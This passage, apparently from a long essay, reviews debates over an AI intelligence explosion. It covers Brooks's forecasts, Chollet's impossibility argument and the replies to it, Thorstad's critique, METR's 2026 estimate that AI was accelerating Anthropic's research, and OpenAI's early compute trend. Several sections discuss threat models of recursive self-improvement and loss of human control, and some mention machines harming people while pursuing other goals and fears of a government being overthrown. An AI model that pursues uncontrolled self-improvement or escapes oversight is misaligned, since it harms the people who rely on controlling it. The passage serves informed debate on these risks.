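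However, most of Brooks's predictions give a "no earlier than" date, so they are wrong only if the event happens before that date. His prediction about a robot like a dog, for example, will be right even if nobody ever builds one. Such predictions took some courage in 2018, when others were promising the same things within a few years, but they don't show that he knows when anything will happen. Only two predictions in the table have a "by" date. Brooks himself seems unsure how to read the others, because he described the 2030 and 2035 dates for home robots as in danger when progress was slow, and slow progress makes a "no earlier than" prediction more likely to be right.

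In January 2025 Brooks added a verdict between right and wrong for his predictions, which he calls "hemming and hawing". It covers things that seem to have arrived sooner than he predicted but fall short of what their makers had promised. His main example is Waymo, whose taxis operate in San Francisco without drivers. He had predicted that no American city would have a driverless taxi service that let passengers choose where to be picked up and dropped off before 2032. In his view, Waymo doesn't quite count, because remote staff can give a car instructions when its software can't handle a situation, and gig workers close doors that passengers leave open.

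The help from these workers is real, and Brooks is right that companies quietly change what "self-driving" means. But he introduced the new verdict seven years after making his predictions, and it can only save them from being judged too pessimistic. His company, Robust.AI, also sells robots, and he contrasts Waymo with its machines, which he says "just work". To his credit, he doesn't always use the leeway. He predicted that fifty large American cities would not have driverless taxis before 2028, and he decided that services like Waymo's would count, which made the prediction more likely to fail.

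The most generous mark is for large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Brooks had predicted that the next big thing "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027 and that researchers would already have published papers on it by 2018. Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) also counts this as a success. His timing was good, though he admits he was lucky, and the key paper appeared in June 2017. He never claimed to know what the big thing would be, and as late as January 2023 he thought it might be a combination of neural networks and symbolic reasoning.

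But large language models are not beyond deep learning. In the same scorecard, Brooks himself describes them as built on the same sort of networks with many more layers. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026), he placed them at the end of a single line of research that runs from the model neurons of 1943 through deep learning. The prediction as worded in 2018 is therefore still open. This matters because he had expected deep learning to run into its limits, and had predicted that by 2020 the popular press would run stories saying its era was over, but the biggest advance since then came from more deep learning.

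The August post also extends Brooks's argument about deployment. He writes that new research ideas take ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, that even software typically takes twenty years or more to spread widely, and that reshaping an economy takes over fifty. When a reader asked whether these periods were getting shorter, Brooks called this the "this time is different" mistake and said the reader wanted to be among the chosen. He was guessing at the reader's motives, and figures on how fast people had adopted recent technologies would have been a better answer.

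### Programs that read programs

Brooks's clearest misjudgement was his 2017 claim that no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming class. It doesn't appear on the scorecard because he never gave it a date. He meant the claim as evidence against the singularity, since a machine that improves itself by rewriting its own code must first understand that code.

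A year later, in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence III, Hard Things Today*, he wrote that AI able to read, debug and write code was "not even in the same galaxy". He supported this with two tests. In the first, he replaced the descriptive names in a short C routine with single letters and sent it to two colleagues. One ran it repeatedly, crashed it many times and worked out that it was stepping through a list. The other guessed from the pattern of swaps that it reversed the list, and checked this on paper. In the second, Brooks spent a few minutes working out what an unfamiliar function from Apple's text editor did. He guaranteed that no AI program of the day could do the same.

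Coding assistants, which are language models specialised for programming, can now explain both pieces of code in seconds. They may even do better than Brooks on the second. That function puts Unicode first among text encodings, as described in the comment at the top of the code. Brooks concluded that it always puts encodings with one byte per character first, but Unicode needs more than one byte for most characters.

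The first time Brooks used ChatGPT, it gave him detailed instructions for programming Apple's new chips, including plausible names for functions that didn't exist. In his January 2026 scorecard, he reports that coding assistants have evolved rapidly "over the last year or so" and no longer cause programmers such problems. He calls this real progress in a "high impact, but narrow" field.

Brooks could still argue that the assistants perform without being competent, and that producing working code is different from understanding it as a student does. But a machine that rewrites its code and runs better has improved itself, whether or not it understands the code. Brooks also proposed a practical test in 2018, writing that if anyone had a system that could understand his little routine, it would be in every programmer's editing software and productivity would be "through the roof". Such systems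 are now common in that software, though how much they raise productivity is a separate question. None of this shows that an intelligence explosion is near. Brooks described AI systems as containing millions of lines of code in several languages, and designing a better one takes more than programming. But machines learned to read a single page of code within a decade of 2017, when he had treated that as a distant first step.

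Brooks had spent four decades getting robots to work among stairs, clutter and people, and his forecasts did best where machines must do the same. The failed forecast concerned code, which presents none of these obstacles and gives language models an enormous amount of material to learn from. Another forecast in the 2018 essay may fail for the same reason. Brooks was "supremely confident" that no AI program would meet the requirements for an MIT degree for more than fifty years. Those requirements include a swimming test, but he also cited a program that had outperformed MIT students in calculus in 1961, of which little had come. Apart from the swimming test, most of the degree consists of the kind of work at which language models have improved fastest.

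## François Chollet's argument that an intelligence explosion is impossible

In November 2017, two months after Brooks's essay, François Chollet published *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Chollet was an engineer at Google who had created Keras, a software library that many programmers used to build neural networks. Brooks had told a reader that there was no evidence that superintelligence was possible. Chollet made a narrower but bolder claim about takeoff, that an intelligence explosion could not happen. He accepted that civilisation might one day produce machines more intelligent than any single person, but he rejected Good's argument that such a machine would then design a better one, and so on.

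### The argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written about the intelligence explosion since the 1990s, quotes most of the essay in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet's case has four premises:

1. Intelligence is specific to a situation. Nobody has a general ability to solve problems, only an ability to solve certain kinds. A human brain is specialised in being human, and a newborn's brain in the body of an octopus might not survive more than a few days.
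2. The environment limits what a brain can do. A clever person raised in the jungle is "but a hairless ape", and people with exceptionally high IQs neither take over the world nor solve its great problems.
3. Much human intelligence lies outside the brain, in language, books, computers and science. Civilisation as a whole will build superhuman AI. No single mind, human or artificial, can design one better than itself.
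4. Self-improving systems already exist, and they don't explode. Science, for example, produces tools that speed up science. But when one part of such a system improves, another part becomes a bottleneck, so overall progress is roughly linear.

Chollet concluded that intelligent machines would become part of a process of improvement that has been going on for centuries, and that this process would continue at about the same pace.

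Chollet's most important premise is that self-improving systems can grow only linearly. If that is true, there will be no explosion, whatever intelligence turns out to be. But even if his points about situations, environments and culture are all true, a large population of machines with its own tools and shared knowledge might still improve explosively. Critics nevertheless paid a lot of attention to his claim that general intelligence doesn't exist, because he had written that a theorem proved it.

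### The no free lunch theorem

David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known version of the theorem in 1997. Suppose a program is looking for the highest value of an unknown function *f*, and can only try one point after another. Let *d* be the list of values it has found after *m* different tries. Then for any two search methods *a* and *b*,

*Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b)*

where each sum runs over every possible function *f* on a finite set of points with a finite set of values. In words, if every possible problem counts equally, all methods have the same chance of producing any given list of results. A method that beats blind guessing on some problems must do worse than guessing on others.

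Chollet stated the theorem correctly. The difficulty is that it covers "every possible problem", and in almost all of these the values follow no pattern, so trying one point gives no information about the next.

Yudkowsky explained what follows from this with a coin that may be biased. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula from the eighteenth century, assumes that the coin has some fixed bias and that every bias is equally likely beforehand. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the probability of heads on the next flip is

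*(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)*

After 150 heads and 75 tails, this gives 151/227, or about 66.5%, for heads and 76/227, or about 33.5%, for tails. Someone who instead assumes that every *sequence* of heads and tails is equally likely can learn nothing from the record. The sequence that continues with heads is as likely as the one that continues with tails, so the probability of heads on the next flip is always 50%.

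If the coin favours heads by two to one, a person who follows Laplace's rule and bets on heads will win about two bets in three, while someone who guesses at random will win half. Averaged over all possible sequences, the two strategies do equally well, as the theorem implies. But if all sequences were equally likely, 225 flips would produce 150 or more heads less than once in a million attempts, so anyone who sees that many heads has good reason to believe that the flips follow a pattern.

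Some methods are also more general than others. Laplace's rule works for a coin with any bias, whereas a rule that always assigns heads a 73% probability works for only one. A person is more general still, and will notice if heads and tails strictly alternate, while Laplace's rule would keep giving heads a probability near 50%. The theorem doesn't imply that no method can be more general than a person. Yudkowsky repeatedly asked why Chollet's argument wouldn't also prove that people can't be much more capable than chimpanzees.

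Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas who studies the limits of computation, was ruder in *Quickies*, a blog post of December 2017. He called the theorem trivial and thought that citing it to show the limits of AI was "not a promising sign". He also thought the essay came nowhere near his field's standard for proving that something is impossible. He found some of its criticisms valuable, but Chollet's certainty seemed to him as unwarranted as Kurzweil's near-certainty on the other side.

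Aaronson also said he had changed his mind about AI risk. A decade earlier, it had been far from obvious that known methods would work so well with faster computers and more data. Many of the AI researchers he trusted most now thought that perhaps people should start worrying. He still considered climate change and nuclear war more pressing than AI, but no longer by a wide margin.

### Environment and culture

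Chollet also gave examples that did not depend on the theorem. Yudkowsky agreed that a brain needs experience, but said this doesn't show that it needs a lot. People can learn to fly aeroplanes, for instance, though their ancestors never had to. He answered Chollet's point about culture with the example of Go. Human players learn from masters and centuries of recorded games, and no one could reinvent that knowledge alone. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and surpassed it in three days.

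Go is an unusually favourable case, however, because a computer can play millions of games against itself without waiting for anything in the outside world. A program that learned medicine by trial and error would have to wait for patients to recover. About two years after the essay, in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview *François Chollet*, Chollet conceded that explosive improvement was probably possible "to some extent" in a single field.

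Chollet's evidence about clever people is weaker than it looks. Human brains are similar in size and design, so the differences between people reveal little about what a brain a hundred times larger or a million times faster could do. Aaronson also named von Neumann, Newton and Einstein as people whose intelligence did bring extraordinary results. Chollet replied in the interview that Einstein achieved what he did because he met a big problem at the right time, and that many equally gifted people may never have done so. This is plausible, but a machine would need less luck if people could copy it thousands of times and set the copies to work on thousands of problems.

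Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, was the most sympathetic of these critics. He read the essay because of Aaronson's review, expecting to dislike it, but agreed with parts of it, though not with the title. He agreed with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely explains why some people have had great influence, citing William James Sidis, an American child prodigy whose later life was sad. He also disliked the habit of describing computer systems as a new species, which he compared to explaining the weather by gods.

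But Barak argued that a simulated population of average people, larger and faster than the real one, would speed up scientific discovery without anyone having to simulate a genius. Such a population could have its own culture and divide up its work, so Chollet's points about isolated brains wouldn't apply to it. Unlike Chollet, Barak also thought that science was accelerating, because scientists use their discoveries to make further ones.

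### Is scientific progress linear?

Chollet said in the interview that science consumes exponentially growing resources but makes linear progress. People who think its output is growing exponentially, he said, tend to count papers and patents, which mostly reflect how many people are working. He preferred a study by the physicist Michael Nielsen, in which experts rated the significance of major discoveries from the past century or more. Significance per decade had stayed about the same in physics, biology and medicine.

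Yudkowsky largely agreed that recent scientific progress had been linear, but blamed human bureaucracies, which a single machine would not have. He also objected that the world economy has grown exponentially despite bottlenecks, because people find ways around them.

Part of this disagreement is about how to measure progress. If experts had rated the significance of each new generation of chips under Moore's law, they might have given every generation the same mark. Progress would then have looked linear, even though the number of components on a chip was growing exponentially. A flat graph of experts' ratings therefore can't rule out explosive growth in what machines can do.

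Bottlenecks are a more serious obstacle. Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers whose brains ran a thousand times faster, with access to computers but no new experiments in physics or biology. He guessed that progress might be 50 times faster. On a simple model, this implies that faster thinking can't speed up about 2% of the work. If that share were a tenth, progress would be only about ten times faster. Neither Yudkowsky's guess nor Chollet's claim that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI was based on measurements.

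### Three kinds of growth

A simplified version of Bostrom's formula makes the disagreement precise:

*dI/dt = cI^k*

Here *I* is the level of machine intelligence, *c* is a constant, and *k* measures how strongly the current level speeds up further improvement. If *k* is 0, machines improve by the same amount each year, which is Chollet's linear progress. If *k* is between 0 and 1, they improve by more each year, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If *k* is 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. If *k* is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last, and the formula reaches infinity at a definite date.

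The table starts with *I* = 1 and *c* = 0.1 per year, so intelligence initially grows at 10% a year in all three cases.

| *k* | Solution after *t* years | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | *I* after 9.9 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | (1 + *t*/20)² | 8.3 years | 11.7 years | 16.6 years | 2.2 |
| 1 | *e*^(*t*/10) | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 2.7 |
| 2 | 1/(1 − *t*/10) | 5 years | 2.5 years | 1.25 years | 100 |

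With *k* = 2, intelligence would become infinite after ten years. Nothing physical can do that, so the equation must stop being accurate before then. The important question is how much intelligence machines would gain before that point. The three cases are also hard to tell apart in the early years. After one year, *I* is 1.10 with *k* = 1/2 and 1.11 with *k* = 2, so *k* would be hard to infer from a short run of noisy data.

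### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, disputes the assumption that *k* would be high enough for long enough in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). Unlike Chollet, he accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He asks why anyone should expect growth to accelerate from there until machines are thousands of times more intelligent than people.

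Even exponential growth can be too slow for an explosion. Intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold at 2% a year, and 20 years if it doubled every two years. Most advocates therefore assume that *k* is above 1. Thorstad cites a model of Bostrom's in which intelligence first doubles after 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite about three days later.

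Rapid growth is common but seldom lasts, and Thorstad gives population as a warning example. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted population figures to a curve that reached infinity in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the forecasts Thorstad cites have the population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

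He also argues that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars spent on research, and by the 2000s they approved less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the research needed to keep up Moore's law grew eighteenfold.

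This is the best argument against an explosion, and it supports Chollet's point without relying on experts' ratings of discoveries. But diminishing returns do not by themselves keep *k* below 1, as the Moore's law figures show. At one doubling every two years, chips went through between 21 and 22 doublings in that period. If effort had to rise eighteenfold over the same period, each doubling took about 14% more research than the one before, and companies met the need by hiring more people.

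If each doubling had also doubled the research that chips could do on their own successors, the next doubling would have needed 1.14 times the work from twice the workforce, and would have taken only 57% as long. Growth would have been explosive despite the diminishing returns. This didn't happen because chips needed human designers and expensive factories. If an AI system could do all of AI research, each improvement to it would also increase the research done on its successors, unless experiments or computing power held the work back.

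Thorstad thinks it should be uncontroversial that the singularity hypothesis is false. That is too strong, although he is right that its advocates have to show why growth would continue. He also sets a very high bar for the hypothesis, taking it to require machines that exceed people by as much as people exceed mice. If growth accelerated and then stopped at ten times the human level, the hypothesis as he defines it would be false, but people might still be unable to control the machines.

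### Measurements from inside the laboratories

When Thorstad wrote, outsiders had little direct evidence of how much AI was speeding up AI research. Far more became available in 2026. From August to October, METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had staff working at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They saw test results for unreleased models and interviewed about fifteen people.

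The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's estimate that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate relies largely on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test scores. On that index, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

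METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, had not caused the change. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. If each point on the index represents the same percentage gain in ability, *k* = 1 corresponds to steady growth, and *k* above 1 corresponds to accelerating growth caused by AI. But one year of faster growth isn't enough to show whether it will last.

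METR also listed its own doubts, which Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved. Progress in the earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look faster. But the estimate could prove too low if AI takes over more kinds of research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a report on a little-known website, gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR did the analysis, and only 1.4 when it included models from every developer. The 1.4 estimate fits the suspicion that some of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with competitors.

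Bottlenecks show up in these results too. Anthropic staff who used its best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The company as a whole had only doubled its pace. If both figures were right, a little under half of the work would have had no speed-up. METR considered the staff polls very weak evidence because people answered them quickly and informally on Slack. But a large gain for individuals and a much smaller one for the company is the pattern that Chollet's argument predicts, although it doesn't predict that the company would speed up this much.

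METR found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within twelve months. It had little confidence in this conclusion, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the project.

### The redactions

Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that most of the evidence METR found most informative was removed. METR added that much of this evidence could support several interpretations.

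Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. His safety argument is reasonable but also convenient, because it protects Anthropic's business.

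Critics also questioned METR's independence, because it relied on Anthropic for access. Mother Jones reported that a co-author received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR takes no money from AI companies and has since required anyone in that position to withdraw from the work. This reduces the worry about bias, but the evidence is still missing. Outsiders can examine the index figures but must trust METR's judgement on what caused the acceleration and whether anything would stop it.

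### Alarm and doubt after the report

Forecasters still reacted strongly. The AI Futures Project had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an intelligence explosion takes place in 2027. Its members had since moved their forecasts later, but they moved them earlier again in response to the METR report. One member, Eli Lifland, moved his forecast for a superhuman AI researcher, a system able to take over AI research, from about 2030 to 2027. The group gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reports these forecasts, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that some people were overreacting.

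Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board speaking for himself, saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Mother Jones called an overthrow by May an outlier prediction even among people who fear AI. Such statements don't independently confirm an explosion. Lifland and his colleagues said the METR report was the most important reason they changed their minds, so their forecasts depend on the same evidence, most of which they couldn't see either.

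OpenAI published its own figures later in November. On a measure similar to METR's, its models were improving only slightly faster than before. Its researchers still found AI valuable, and many were using tens of thousands of dollars' worth a day. Mother Jones judged the data richer than what METR had been able to publish. An explosion driven by AI research should eventually appear at both companies, but so far only one has reported a large acceleration.

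Ramez Naam, who collected AI researchers' sceptical remarks in 2015, draws on the same kind of internal data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He now argues that forecasters rely on tests that are much tidier than real work. He calculates from the companies' figures that AI at OpenAI succeeded 80% of the time on real research tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes. At Google, the task length was about nine minutes. Forecasts based on test scores gave task lengths 33 and 41 times greater. He also reports that task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than those forecasts implied.

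Naam called Anthropic's redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace. He also cited the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seemed to explain much of the acceleration. This can be consistent with METR's finding on training compute, because training compute is only one of the things an AI company buys.

These figures are strong evidence that AI could not yet do research alone, but weaker evidence that it wasn't speeding research up, since an assistant that reliably completes thousands of short tasks can save a laboratory a lot of time. In METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published on 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added that the abilities of public models were also getting harder to measure.

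The evidence up to November 2026 counts against Chollet's claim that recursive improvement stays linear, at least at one company and over one year, but it doesn't establish that *k* is above 1. The researchers surveyed in 2016 judged the argument for explosive progress without such measurements.

### Chollet's test

By 2019, Chollet had changed how he talked about general intelligence. His paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks differ from that experience. On this definition, a system can be more or less general, which is close to what Yudkowsky had argued with the coin. Chollet still held that every intelligence is specialised to some degree.

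The paper introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle gives a few examples of a grid before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Most people find this fairly easy. Because every puzzle uses a different rule, a program can't succeed just by memorising answers.

Language models did very badly for several years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 reached 87.5% using a great deal of computing power, and in 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% at a cost of 52 cents a puzzle. By then Chollet and his colleagues at the ARC Prize Foundation had written harder versions of the test. The third, released in March 2026, consists of small interactive worlds, all of which people can solve. The best AI score at its release was 0.5%. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra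 on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives that model a score of 62.7% in September under the conditions the foundation uses to compare models. The model scored 99.9% with memory-management features designed by OpenAI. The foundation did not claim that the model was AGI.

These results make Chollet's 2017 description of AI as "hyper specialized in extremely narrow tasks" out of date. They are weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion, because solving an unfamiliar puzzle is far short of running a research programme, and most of the bottlenecks he had in mind are outside the AI system itself.

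In 2025 Chollet told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that he now expected AGI in about five years rather than ten, because AI systems had begun to adapt to problems they had not seen before. His new estimate of around 2030 is much earlier than the date most researchers gave in the surveys. His essay was about what would happen after such a machine existed, so the new estimate doesn't contradict it.

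## Laboratories that said they were building it, and their critics, 2015–2019

Chollet worked for Google, which also owned DeepMind, where one of the founders had long expected human-level AI in the 2020s. Researchers who answered Musk and Hawking could point out that neither man built AI systems. But DeepMind and OpenAI did build them, and their leaders openly intended to build a machine as capable as a person. Some of these leaders thought it might come soon, citing as evidence that the computing power used in the best-known AI systems was growing about tenfold a year. The labs' critics were also specialists, and argued mostly about whether the methods could work.

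### Legg's forecast

Shane Legg published his forecast while he was a researcher at University College London, the year before he co-founded DeepMind. He had predicted for ten years that roughly human-level AGI would arrive in 2025. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) gave a probability distribution over dates. The most likely year was still about 2025, the average was 2028, and he was 90% sure it would arrive between 2018 and 2036.

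Legg's forecast had its peak in 2025 and its average in 2028. People later quoted it as a 50% chance by 2028, which isn't quite what he wrote. Legg explained that the probability he gave to the 2030s had pulled the average up. In 2011 he described the forecast as a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of late dates. A log-normal curve with that peak and average reaches 50% in about 2027.

Legg thought that computing power would soon stop being the obstacle and that the remaining problem was finding the right algorithms. Neuroscientists had found that the brain learns from reward in much the same way as some existing programs, which he took as a hint about how to design an AGI. In the comments, Carl Shulman, who studied the risks of AI, asked how Legg could be 90% sure of an 18-year window when equally knowledgeable people disagreed. Legg replied that very few people followed both neuroscience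 and AI, and that those he had asked gave similar dates, though he admitted that his sample might be biased. Shulman had the stronger case, because agreement among a handful of like-minded people is little reason for so much confidence.

Two of Legg's shorter-term forecasts can now be checked, and both were early, though not absurdly so. He expected supercomputers to reach 10¹⁸ operations a second by 2020, and the first to reach that speed on the standard test did so in 2022. In 2011 he also expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, meaning one system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language. At the end of 2019 separate programs could do most of these things, but no single program did them all.

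### Altman and OpenAI

In February 2015, Sam Altman was president of Y Combinator, a firm that invests in young companies, and did not yet run an AI laboratory. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, written that month, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Like Bostrom, whose book he recommended, he thought a machine was more likely to destroy people while pursuing some other goal than out of malice. As a student in Stanford's AI laboratory, he had learned that programs often reach their goals in ways nobody predicted.

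Altman was much less definite about timing. He wrote that it was hard to have strong opinions about whether such machines were ten or a hundred years away, and in March, in *Machine intelligence, part 2*, he put them "probably still decades away". He called it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to accept the danger but be sure that it was remote. Ng had taken that position the same month with his remark about Mars. Altman was right that nobody had grounds for such certainty, but he gave no data for his own claim that progress was "double exponential".

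In *Technology predictions*, Altman listed famous failed forecasts and added the view that superhuman machine intelligence is ridiculous. In his second post on machine intelligence, he proposed regulation under which companies would show regulators what their systems could do, people would approve each round of self-improvement, and the first superhuman machine would do nothing except detect others. He conceded that nobody knew how to build such a machine. He thanked the people who read his drafts, especially Dario Amodei, who was then working in Ng's laboratory at Baidu.

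OpenAI opened that December with Altman and Musk as co-chairs. Its founding statement (OpenAI, 2015) described a non-profit that wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that he expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence and that everyone would be able to use it. This plan alarmed some people who shared his fears. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) compares it to a world in which anyone can build a nuclear bomb at home, but a small mistake in building it sets it off. In the analogy, the intellectual and financial elites send the instructions to every household so that no country can monopolise the weapon, and both hemispheres are destroyed within a week.

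In April 2018 OpenAI published a Charter that defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This standard is easier to meet than the survey definition of HLMI, which required machines to beat people at every task, and a system could meet it without being a superintelligence. OpenAI wrote that the timeline to AGI "remains uncertain". It also promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But OpenAI itself would judge both the odds and the other project's values, so the promise bound it only loosely.

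Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and research director, went further in a talk on 9 November 2018. According to Synced's *OpenAI Founder* (2018), he said that OpenAI had reviewed six years of progress and concluded that "near term AGI should be taken as a serious possibility". He pointed to the error rate on ImageNet, which had fallen from 26% in 2011 to 3.1% in 2016, to better machine translation and realistic generated images, and to programs that beat professionals at Go and the video game Dota 2. These were all improvements at particular tasks, and none measured how far a program was from doing most jobs. Sutskever's claim was also hard to prove wrong, because it came without a probability or a deadline. In an interview with Voices in AI (2019), he said machines smarter than humans might be "tens of years" away or might arrive at some unknown date.

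### Counting operations

OpenAI's best evidence came from *AI and compute* (2018), an analysis led by Amodei, who had joined the laboratory in 2016. The analysis estimates how many arithmetic operations it took to train well-known systems, from AlexNet, the network that won ImageNet in 2012, to AlphaGo Zero and its successor. The unit is the petaflop/s-day, which is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or about 10²⁰ operations.

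AlexNet shows how the counting works. It trained on 1.2 million images and saw each one 90 times. One image took about 0.75 billion steps, each a multiplication and an addition, so each step counts as two operations. The network also had to adjust its connections after each image, which made training about three times as expensive as labelling alone:

*1.2 million × 90 × 0.75 billion × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁷ operations ≈ 0.006 petaflop/s-days*

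OpenAI checked this figure against the hardware. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two graphics chips. Assuming the chips ran at a third of their top speed, this again gives about 0.006.

AlphaGo Zero took about 1,860 petaflop/s-days, more than 300,000 times as many. That is about 18 doublings in a little over five years, or one every 3.4 months. If computing power had doubled every two years, as under Moore's law, it would have grown only about sevenfold.

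OpenAI chose about fifteen well-known results that had used a lot of computing power for their time, so the line tracks the most computationally demanding systems rather than typical ones. With more systems and data up to mid-2021, the doubling time is about six months. OpenAI also listed important results that had needed very little computing power. One was the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind GPT-2 and nearly every later language model. That work used 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about a twenty-thousandth of AlphaGo Zero's total.

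In June 2018 OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman presented the trend to two subcommittees of the US House of Representatives as a reason AGI might come sooner than people thought. In *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, he expected the growth to continue for at least five years and concluded that data and computing power were "rapidly becoming less significant bottlenecks". He admitted that nobody knew whether this would be enough for AGI, and advised against confidence in either direction. The same numbers could also mean that computing power was a serious bottleneck and that laboratories were paying more each year to get past it.

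### What the trend would cost

OpenAI acknowledged that cost would eventually end the trend, but thought spending could still grow substantially, because the hardware for the largest runs cost only a few million dollars and the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, a post for AI Impacts, calculated how long the trend could continue. He started from a cost of about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, including the experiments that led up to it.

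With a doubling every 3.5 months, the figure OpenAI first published, the computing power in the largest run grows tenfold every 0.97 years. Meanwhile the price of a given amount of computing falls tenfold every 4 to 12 years. If price falls tenfold in *p* years, the number of tenfold increases in cost per year is

*1/0.97 − 1/p*

Carey assumed that the largest technology companies could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google. Carey also assumed that the American government could spend $200 billion, or 1% of the country's output, the same share it spent on the Manhattan Project at the project's peak.

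| Price of computing falls tenfold every | Cost of the largest run rises tenfold every | Cost reaches $20 billion after | Cost reaches $200 billion after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.28 years | 4.2 years | 5.5 years |
| 12 years | 1.05 years | 3.5 years | 4.5 years |

Carey's own times are up to 9% too long because, in a footnote, he treats 0.97 as the number of tenfold increases per year instead of the number of years per tenfold increase, but this doesn't affect his conclusion. Companies would be unable to keep up with the trend by about 2022, and the government by about 2024. Special-purpose chips a thousand times cheaper to run would add three or four years, so he estimated that the trend could last ten years at most.

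But Carey also saw that a few more years of growth at this pace might give a program enough computing power to learn what an 18-year-old knows, if its algorithm were as efficient as the brain's. He took the median of several estimates of the computing power needed to simulate a brain, 10¹⁸ operations a second. At that rate, simulating a brain for 18 years would take about 7 million petaflop/s-days, which the trend would reach in about three and a half years.

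The second condition matters more than the first. On the lowest estimate Carey cites, a childhood takes about 200 petaflop/s-days of computation. AlphaGo Zero had already used nine times that much and could only play Go. The highest estimate is 7 × 10¹³ petaflop/s-days, which no company or government could have paid for. Carey also suggested a simpler test: anyone who thought AGI was further from AlphaGo Zero than AlphaGo Zero was from AlexNet should expect it to take more than six years, which it did.

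That December, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* (2018), Ben Garfinkel argued that the trend was, if anything, bad news. Everyone already knew how much AI had improved since 2012, he reasoned, so if the improvement had taken far more computing power than people thought, each unit of computing power had achieved less than they thought. Progress that people might have credited to fewer than three doublings of computing power had taken eighteen. And if the growth in computing power couldn't last, progress would slow when it stopped, and AI would by then be less advanced than people had hoped. In other fields, such as drug research, people treat fast-rising costs as a warning, and Garfinkel asked why AI should be different.

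One possible answer is that general intelligence appears once programs have about as much computing power as a brain. If so, past returns are a poor guide, and reaching that threshold early is good news. Garfinkel discussed this possibility but thought it hard to establish, as Carey's range of estimates shows.

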